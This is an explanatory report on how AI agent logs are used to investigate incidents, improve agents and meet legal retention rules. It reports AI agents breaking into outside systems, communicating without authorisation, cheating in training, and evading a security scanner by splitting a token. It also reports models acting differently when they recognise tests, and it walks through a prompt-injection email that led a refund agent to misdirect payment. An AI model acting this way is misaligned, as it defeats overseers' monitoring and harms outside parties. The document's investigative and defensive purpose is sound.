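According to the footnotes to the report by Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI at first planned a single visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited the researchers back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data, and again on 15 and 16 August to work with the larger set of transcripts. The researchers published on 26 August and took no payment apart from the computing credit.

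They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the prototype that had driven the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers, so they could not test an explanation by rerunning the agents with one thing changed.

OpenAI also set the scope. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The seven questions covered only the models, their instructions, their conduct and the test. The researchers could not assess the company's safeguards, how far the security breach went, or how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

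The agreed questions do not cover the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, although the agreed dates do. Neither covers the observation of late May. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who saw the warnings and what they decided. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but a company's own contractor is a weaker check than an investigator who is free to publish.

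OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the researchers' private version, and they had to paraphrase others. It also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. The researchers state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. This is useful because readers can't judge missing passages themselves and have to rely on someone who has read them to say whether they mattered.

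The researchers also faced a subtler pressure. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Such frankness is unusual, but any investigator who depends on a company's invitation will face the same pressure.

Critics could reasonably object that an investigation on these terms cannot hold a company to account, because the company chose the questions, supplied the evidence and edited the result. Still, the alternative in July 2026 was probably no outside investigation, and this one contradicted or refined the public account in several places. The terms also improved during the work, with extra visits and a larger set of transcripts, but only because OpenAI agreed to the changes.

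The researchers had previously published a proposal for what such investigations should cover, and they list three questions from it that this one left out: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answering the first and third would require records from many other runs, going back months, while the second would require access to the model.

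### Records that nobody had read

OpenAI has since investigated part of this itself, and says it searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common over time in the training that contributed to the prototype. Unauthorised communication between agents remained roughly as frequent, but serious cases rose sharply.

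These signs were in the records during the training. OpenAI was monitoring its models' reasoning at the time, but it concentrated on agents that its own staff used for coding and paid less attention to research runs. The reviewers also knew what to search for, which nobody did in May.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI designed or adjusted the system after it knew what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be. An alert on 9 or 10 July also might not have stopped the break-in, because OpenAI had already received one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and had let the run continue.

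| Event | Date | Days until OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first write a file to the package server | 20 April | 91 |
| First message on the board | 12 May | 69 |
| A team notices the board and the internet access | About 26 May | About 55 |
| Alert about network scanning | 27 June | 23 |
| Alert after the server fails | 5 July | 15 |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 9 |

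Delays this long affect how long logs need to be kept. IBM advises companies to keep logs for at least 90 days, given the time it usually takes to detect an intrusion and collect the evidence. A company that kept logs for exactly 90 days would have deleted the 20 April entry one day before OpenAI made the connection. With a 30-day limit, the investigators would have had the 27 June alert but nothing from May, so the message board would have looked like something the agents invented that summer.

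## How logs are used to improve agents

By mid-April, the retailer's engineer knows how a stranger's email led the agent to pay €1,840 into the wrong account. The agent still has the same instructions, tools and harness, so another such email could have the same result. She has to decide what to change and check whether it works.

### Two wrong refunds with different causes

She first looks for similar cases by comparing, for each of the 10,000 refunds since January, the account that received the money with the one that made the original payment. Suppose she finds one more mismatch, a €260 refund on 17 March. No stranger had written about that order. The log shows that the order tool returned bank details from an older order by the same customer, and that the agent copied them correctly into the refund call. An update to the tool a week earlier had introduced the error.

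The two refunds look alike in the bank's records, but a repair that fixes one may not fix the other. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs the model that assigns causes to look for the first failure in a run and to treat the final error as a symptom. On 3 March, the agent first went wrong when it accepted the stranger's claim. On 17 March it did nothing wrong, so the engineer has to look for the cause outside the agent. *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a changed data format in one agent causes a second agent's tool call to fail, and then a third agent's check. Repairing only the tool call would leave the format problem in place.

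The retailer could intervene in several places.

| Place | Change | 3 March refund | 17 March refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model not to take payment details from emails | May help, if the model complies | No effect |
| Harness code | Label each email as coming from the customer, staff or an outsider | Removes one cause | No effect |
| Order tool | Return only the details of the order requested | No effect | Removes the cause |
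| Refund tool | Remove the account field, so that money goes back where it came from | Prevents the payment | Prevents the payment |
| Permissions | Require approval for any new account, and show the account on screen | Gives a supervisor the chance to stop it | Gives a supervisor the chance to stop it |
| Training | Teach the model to doubt claims in outside text | May help, but probably only the supplier can do it | No effect |

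Changing the refund tool protects the money best because it works even when the model is mistaken. But it leaves both causes in place. A stranger could still write that the customer had moved house, and the agent might send her replacement table to him. The order tool would also keep returning old details for other tasks. The retailer should change the refund tool first, then label the emails and correct the order tool. Staff would need to pay customers who have closed their old accounts.

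### Replay, tests and the rate after release

To check the repairs, the engineer reruns both sessions using test copies of the tools, which don't move any money. She leaves the account field in the refund tool for now so she can see which account the agent chooses.

Suppose she runs each session 50 times. With nothing changed, the agent chooses the wrong account in 31 runs of the first session and all 50 of the second. After she labels the emails, failures in the first session fall to 4, but the second still fails all 50 times. After she also corrects the order tool, the second session has no failures and the first still has 4. Four failures in 50 are too many for a system that pays out money, so the retailer still needs the change to the refund tool.

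The engineer then adds both sessions to the tests that the agent must pass before each release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the request, the starting state, the trace, the outcome, the result of any check and the reviewer's notes together so that the case is easier to rebuild. She should also add variations, such as a stranger's email about a new delivery address. The tests need to include ordinary refunds that the agent should complete, because an agent that refused every refund would pass a test made only of attacks. If she adjusts the instructions until every case passes, she also needs cases that she did not use for tuning.

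The last step is to measure the rate of wrong refunds after release. Two wrong refunds in 10,000 is a rate of 1 in 5,000, so by the same arithmetic as for rare faults in a sample of sessions, the retailer would need about 15,000 refunds without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. The rate also depends on how many strangers write in. Among outside emails that contain bank details or addresses, the share that the agent acts on is a more useful measure. It would also show whether the cause remains after the refund tool has stopped the payments.

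This cycle is sensible engineering, but there is little direct evidence that it improves agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that it cites no controlled result to support its own version.

### Lists of failure types

A team with hundreds of faults needs categories to decide what to repair first. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a list for systems in which several agents work together. Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and derived the categories from what they saw. The final list has 14 failure types in three groups:

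- flaws in the system's design, such as an agent that repeats steps or doesn't recognise that a task is complete
- failures between agents, as when one withholds information that another needs
- failures to verify the work.

A model then used the list to label 1,642 traces from seven systems.

Cemri and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Three annotators reached 0.88 over three rounds of five traces. Between rounds they discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions, so people who had only read the list might agree less. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop the list. The model that labelled the full collection reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human experts and found 77% of the failures they had marked.

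The list led to at least one fix with a measured effect. In ChatDev, where agents play the staff of a software company, one agent was ending discussions without the chief executive agent's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final say, which contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success. They caution that reliable systems often need more than isolated fixes.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) assign each failed run a single cause, based on the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. They labelled 170 failed runs using nine categories, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run. Three annotators reached an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 of the runs. The collection includes 39 failures from a simulated retailer whose agent handles returns and exchanges. In a third of these, the agent lacked information it needed to complete the task. In about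 a fifth, it misinterpreted what a tool had returned. The 3 March refund probably belongs in this second group.

The 17 March refund has no obvious place among the nine categories. The system failure category covers connection problems, but the order tool worked normally and returned the wrong data. A company that adopts a published list therefore needs an "other" category, and someone has to read what ends up in it. A list written from scratch can also miss failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an early in-house list that left out the most common failure types in the project's own traces, although public lists covered related ones.

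Counting errors only in failed runs can also lead a team to fix the wrong problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that debate a question over several rounds. It drew its error categories from 3,211 failed debates, then labelled 500 successful ones for comparison. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, so they did little to explain which debates failed. The agents kept to a mistaken view of the question in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list by Cemri and colleagues to other agents and found that repeated steps were common in both successful and failed runs, so an engineer who saw only the failures might spend time removing harmless repetition.

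Pitre and colleagues also compared designs on the same questions, changing one factor at a time. Letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The agents used fairly small, freely available models, so the figures may not hold for stronger ones. Still, this kind of comparison is much better evidence that a remedy works than a count of error types.

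Labelling the causes of failures automatically adds some uncertainty. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models received the same answers and the same definitions of failure but assigned different causes. They received only the final response and the correct answer, which may explain much of the variation.

### What teams with deployed agents do

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

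Of the 31 practitioners who answered the question on testing, 74% had people review their agents' work, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rules. These percentages are rough because so few people answered. The interviewed teams that used a judge sent its low-confidence verdicts to experts, and some also had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no fixed set of tests and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of different versions with live users. Four of the other five used existing material, such as logs, support tickets and older test cases, to build theirs. One difficulty is that teams may not learn the right answer for a long time. A team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

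When something went wrong, teams mostly changed the agent's instructions, tools or freedom to act. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a supplier's model without further training. They considered training laborious, and they might have to repeat it whenever the supplier released a new version. New versions caused problems even without training. One team kept an old model running alongside its replacement because the upgrade could break parts of the agent that depended on the old model's behaviour.

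Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. The data are about a year old, and automated testing may have become more common since.

### Corrective changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they used records of failures to change their models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) concerns a model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that earlier tests had not covered. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the scanner would not detect the token.

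OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, without giving figures, and that it rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

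OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access. The same day, it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements can be true because the agents in the attack were running in research tests without the product safeguards. The repair to the product did not cover those tests.

OpenAI's August report on the attack contains a longer plan. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes at Anthropic after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Most of these changes were presented without a measurement of their effect.

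| Change | Stage | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tighter network isolation for research runs | Being introduced | None |
| OpenAI: alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's finding | Goal | None |
| OpenAI: pause a run if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Announced rule | None |
| OpenAI: define who may stop a run or approve a restart | In preparation | None |
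| Anthropic: block attempts to escape a test before the action runs | In use | Reliable on recorded incidents; no figures |
| Anthropic: review and repair training tasks | In use | Over 10% of tasks flagged; no before-and-after rate of misbehaviour |

The fourth change best fits the record of 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the agents and let the run continue. Its value will depend on what staff decide next time, and replaying the agents cannot test that.

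OpenAI built a new test from the incident. In preliminary experiments, it found that agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions from its products. The report calls the product ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. The result is useful evidence that the harness matters, but it does not measure the effect of any change made after the attack. OpenAI will continue to run some tests without its cyber safeguards.

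According to Anthropic's post, the company noticed in February that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught it this. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and it let flagged tasks back in only after someone had repaired them. Human reviewers still mistook some of the monitors' warnings for false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use longer.

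Anthropic then trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, to test whether such tasks could cause the behaviour seen in the summer's incidents. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The comparison supports repairing the tasks, but it doesn't show how much the April repairs achieved, because the training was far more concentrated than an ordinary run.

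Anthropic's search for similar cases shows how hard the first step of the cycle can be. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. In August it realised that the scan had missed some transcripts with internet access, and it found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first screen selected 9.2 million of these for a model to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar severity. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, criticised Anthropic for not starting its search until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

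### Limits of replay

OpenAI notes that its model might not repeat the same action in a replay, because the model's behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. The retailer would have a similar problem if the order file had changed since March.

A single recorded run can misrepresent how an agent usually behaves. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran the session from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. It may have stopped the first time by luck, and a company with only the original transcript might have concluded that the model did not need fixing.

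An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic recreated part of its worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might do so less often in a real system, or they could wrongly convince themselves that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Anthropic's researchers have proposed measuring how easily a reader can tell test transcripts from real ones, according to the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. This would help a company judge how far to trust its replays.

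Passing every existing test is little evidence that an agent or its safeguards will avoid a new kind of failure. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses and failed. The repair appeared to work until agents found another route. Anthropic had never tested agents on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has now added one but expects that other gaps remain.

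A repair can also remove the sign of a problem and leave the cause. Training against suspicious reasoning can teach a model not to write it down, which makes a monitor that relies on the reasoning easier to mislead. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the recorded incidents, a new type that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to treat the attack as having no real consequences. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught it. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but adding training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced the problem on a separate test. Such gains may not last. Claude developed repairs of this kind in an August 2026 experiment, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks.

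The most useful records may be ones that a company isn't free to reuse. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of the deployed agents in their survey retrieved confidential data. Some teams had contracts that barred the model's supplier from training on their users' data, including medical records. These contracts protect patients, but they also keep the supplier from using failures recorded in that data to train a better model.

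The retailer has a smaller version of the problem, because a test copied from the 3 March session would keep the customer's personal details long after the original log was deleted. The engineer can replace these with invented details, but the changes may affect how the model responds, so she should first run the altered session on the old version of the agent. If the old version no longer pays the stranger, the test doesn't reproduce the fault it was meant to detect.

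## What laws and standards require to be recorded and kept

The retailer has so far decided for itself what to log and when to delete it. The EU's AI Act probably allows this for the refund agent, although accounting and data protection law still apply. If the retailer gave a similar agent a more sensitive job, such as deciding which customers may pay in instalments, the Act would require automatic logs kept for at least six months and a file of supporting documents kept for ten years.

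These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, set them to begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. The duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

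### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act classifies AI systems by their purpose. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples of agents that would be high-risk under Annex III, such as those that score credit applications, filter CVs, decide who gets healthcare benefits, price insurance or triage emergency calls. The annex also covers some uses in education, policing, migration and the courts. It does not cover answering customers' emails or issuing refunds. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but this does not make agents high-risk.

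An agent that decides who may pay in instalments would be on the list, because it evaluates people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, the retailer would be the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, because it wrote the harness. It would also be the deployer, the party that uses the system under its authority. The company that rents out the model would be a supplier. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The retailer could use that agreement to obtain records it can't make itself, such as notice of each change to the model.

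A provider can argue that a system on the list is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. The provider must write down that assessment before release and show it to the authorities on request. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as a credit agent almost certainly would.

The rules will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A credit agent that the retailer launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logs that the Act requires of one launched in January 2028. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Letting the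 agent refuse applications without human review would probably count, while correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions would not. Many real changes, such as a new version of the model, fall between the two. To rely on this concession, the retailer would need a good record of its updates.

### What Article 12 asks for and what it leaves open

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their whole lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. This requirement applies to the system's design, so a provider cannot meet it by having staff write up the agent's work afterwards.

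Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the article, sets out three purposes that the logs must serve. For the credit agent, they might work like this:

- **Identifying risks and substantial modifications.** The log shows that refusals doubled for applicants over 60 in the week after a model update.
- **Monitoring by the provider after release.** The log lets the provider compare the agent's decisions with later repayments.
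- **Monitoring by the deployer in use.** The log shows how often staff overrule the agent, and on which applications.

Article 12 also lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, summarises these as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 contains no such list for other systems.

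A provider therefore has a lot of discretion over what to record. The retailer could log the time, the applicant's number, the model version and the decision for each application, and argue that this serves all three purposes. But if a forged payslip misled the agent, an engineer couldn't discover this from the log, because it would not contain the text the model received. The article also doesn't mention the model's reasoning, the results of tool calls or what a supervisor's screen displayed.

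Article 12 does not require logs to be protected against alteration either. Help Net Security's article notes that the word "tamper-proof" does not appear in the text, and argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could change it undetected. It was written by someone developing a tool that signs agents' logs. The argument goes too far, because a bank's record can corroborate an unsigned log.

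Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to deployers to describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. This matters most when a company buys an agent from someone else. If the log records a refusal as "R7", the buyer's staff need to know whether the reason was a low income or a missing document.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to keeping records under the Act. Such guides can help companies interpret the relevant article, but they cannot add to the fields the law requires.

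### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The text mentions data protection law, which could require a company to delete some personal data earlier.

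Article 19 requires providers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the retailer's supplier deletes its copy of the prompts after 30 days, the retailer has probably not broken Article 19, because it never controlled that copy. The retailer would still have to explain how its own system met Article 12 without the deleted prompts.

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the refund complaint and for OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but it is less suitable for credit decisions. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a customer credit on 3 March 2028, and she learns in October that other people with the same income were accepted. If the retailer kept logs for only six months, it could have deleted hers in early September. An authority might decide that six months was not "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a credit system,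 but the Act does not specify a longer period.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep documents about the system available to national authorities for ten years after placing it on the market or putting it into service. These include the technical documentation, the records of the provider's quality management system, any decisions by an outside assessment body, and the declaration that the system complies with the Act. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

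The ten-year rule does not cover the logs. In 2035, an authority could therefore read the retailer's description of how it planned to log credit decisions but might find no log of any decision from 2028. Without those logs, it could assess the system's design but not what happened to a particular applicant.

Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep their AI logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under financial services law. They may need to keep the logs longer if that law sets a longer retention period.

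### Access for authorities

Under Article 21, an authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain the documents needed to show that a system complies, as well as the automatic logs that the provider controls. Deployers have a separate duty to cooperate with the authorities. Someone whose application was rejected has no right to the log under these articles, although Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

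The 2026 amendments generally give the European Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising a system when the same company develops both the system and the model it is built on. This would usually include an agent that OpenAI or Anthropic sells under its own name. The retailer built its agent on someone else's model, so a national authority would supervise it.

AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy data and seal books during an inspection. The amended Act also allows the office to order a company to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance. This power does not appear to be limited to high-risk systems, so it could cover the logs of an ordinary customer service agent if the office needed them to check compliance with another duty under the Act.

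Fines for breaking these obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. They must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to prescribe a template for this plan, but now must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

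Much of the data will have to come from deployers. A hospital that buys an agent will see its mistakes before the developer does, so good monitoring depends on the hospital keeping useful logs and telling the developer what it finds in them. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider, but it does not specify how many sessions they must review.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident, are:

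- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, this could rule out an immediate change to the harness unless the provider has preserved the old version.

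Providers supervised by the AI Office report to it instead of to a national authority. Articles 72 and 73 are not in the chapter that the amendments postponed. But they apply to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't take effect until the later dates, so in practice the duties will probably start then too.

### What the draft standards would add

Two technical standards are meant to fill some of the gaps in Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one designed for the Act. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

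*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that both standards were still unfinished: the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 should follow on 14 June 2027. Providers would then have about six months to redesign their logs before 2 December 2027, and less if either standard is late.

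ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) requires providers to choose which events to log according to risk and to justify those choices in the technical documentation. They must also explain how accurate the timestamps are and how privacy limits the log, and specify what the system does if log storage fills up. This documentation would be useful to an auditor. For example, if the retailer had decided not to log the emails its agent read, it would have to write down why.

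The draft suggests that each entry include items such as a timestamp, a source, an event code and the data itself. The events it lists as possible triggers for logging include user requests and their outcomes, possible attacks, unusual inputs and human interventions. For the 3 March refund, a log of requests and outcomes would have recorded the payment, but not necessarily the stranger's email. According to VDE's summary, the standard doesn't impose a fixed format.

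CEN's draft defines traceability more precisely. For Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct enough of how a system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a narrower aim than finding out why an agent did something. On 3 March, the retailer's agent was the approved version and was issuing a refund, which was its intended purpose. A log could confirm both facts without showing where the account number came from.

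The European draft could also lengthen retention, because if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. For some medical or employment systems, that could take much longer than six months. The draft also requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log, which suits agents because their tools and instructions change often.

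The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify what protection a log needs against alteration. Checks for tampering are optional, because the draft lists them among the things that logging "can include". A provider that could justify weaker protection could satisfy this part of the draft without a hash chain or an outside witness.

### Developers of frontier models

Separate laws cover companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier models. These laws mostly concern the risks of a model as a whole, and they require policies and reports far more often than logs of individual sessions.

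In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet this duty. Signatories agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to keep incident records for at least five years and model documentation for ten. An incident record could contain extracts from an agent's log, but the code sets no general period for keeping logs of ordinary sessions. The EU notes in its amendments that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

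California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may redact published documents, for example to protect trade secrets, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

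The law defines critical incidents narrowly. Most of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Lawyers could argue either way about whether falsified tool calls in a hacking test fit this category. An incident outside every category would not have to be reported under this law, however detailed the logs were.

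New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Meeting that deadline is hard without searchable logs, so the law may encourage developers to keep them even though it mainly covers safety policies and reports.

Illinois SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor could use operational records to check whether a developer had followed its own policy. For example, if the policy requires staff to review every severe alert within an hour, the auditor could test this only by comparing the times of the alerts and reviews. An auditor who assessed only the written policy might never examine those records.

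None of these laws would usually apply to the retailer, because it did not train the model.

### Older rules for securities firms

US brokerage firms have much more specific duties, which regulators wrote long before AI agents existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a firm to record the terms and time of each customer order. The firm must keep these order records and its business communications for three years, and certain core records, such as its daily record of trades, for six. The records must be easy to access for the first two years.

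Unlike the AI Act, the rules also cover the alteration of records. A firm that stores these records electronically can use a system that prevents anyone from rewriting or erasing them or, since 2023, one that keeps a complete audit trail. The audit trail must record every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, so that the firm can recreate the original record.

If a firm's agent emails a client and then enters an order to sell her shares, the existing rules cover the email and the order record even though no employee wrote them. It is less clear whether the firm must keep the model's reasoning, or messages between its agents, as business communications. A cautious firm might keep both, but it would then hold years of text that regulators could ask to see.

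The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, has told firms that its rules apply to AI as they do to other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned that agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority, and that their many-step reasoning can make results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions and decisions and deciding where a person must be involved. For generative AI more broadly, it mentioned storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used. These suggestions created no new legal duties, but they are closer to what an investigator needs than anything in Article 12.

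### Guidance without legal force

Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do, give them identities so that their actions can be traced, and monitor them after release. It also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time. The retailer, for example, would need to check whether nine seconds was long enough for a supervisor to consider a refund.

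In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026. In a concept paper that month, NIST asked how organisations could identify agents, control their permissions, log their actions in a tamper-proof way, and link those actions to the person who authorised them. Kühlewind and Birkholz try to answer largely the same questions in their draft. NIST's work on agents does not bind private companies, but contracts and government purchasing rules often incorporate its guidance.

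### The duties compared

The table separates rules that cover agents' logs from those that mainly cover documents. A dash means the main duty concerns reports or audits rather than storing session logs.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What is kept | How long | Who may see it | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months | Authorities, on reasoned request to the provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
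| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical and quality documents | Ten years | National authorities | Same dates |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitoring plan and data; incident reports | Ten years for the plan, as part of the technical documentation | National authority or AI Office | In practice, probably the same dates |
| EU Code of Practice | Model developers that sign it | Model documentation; incident records | Ten years; at least five years | AI Office | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025 |
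| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Safety framework and reports, with unredacted information | Five years for unredacted information | Public, for published versions; the state, for incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety policies and incident reports | – | The state; the public, for published documents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Results of annual audits | – | Auditor | Audits from 2028 |
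| SEC record rules | US brokerage firms | Orders, communications and accounts | Three or six years | SEC and FINRA | In force |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Organisations that adopt them | Events chosen according to risk | Longer under prEN 18229-1 if harm is irreversible | Depends on access rules the organisation sets | European publication planned for mid-2027 |
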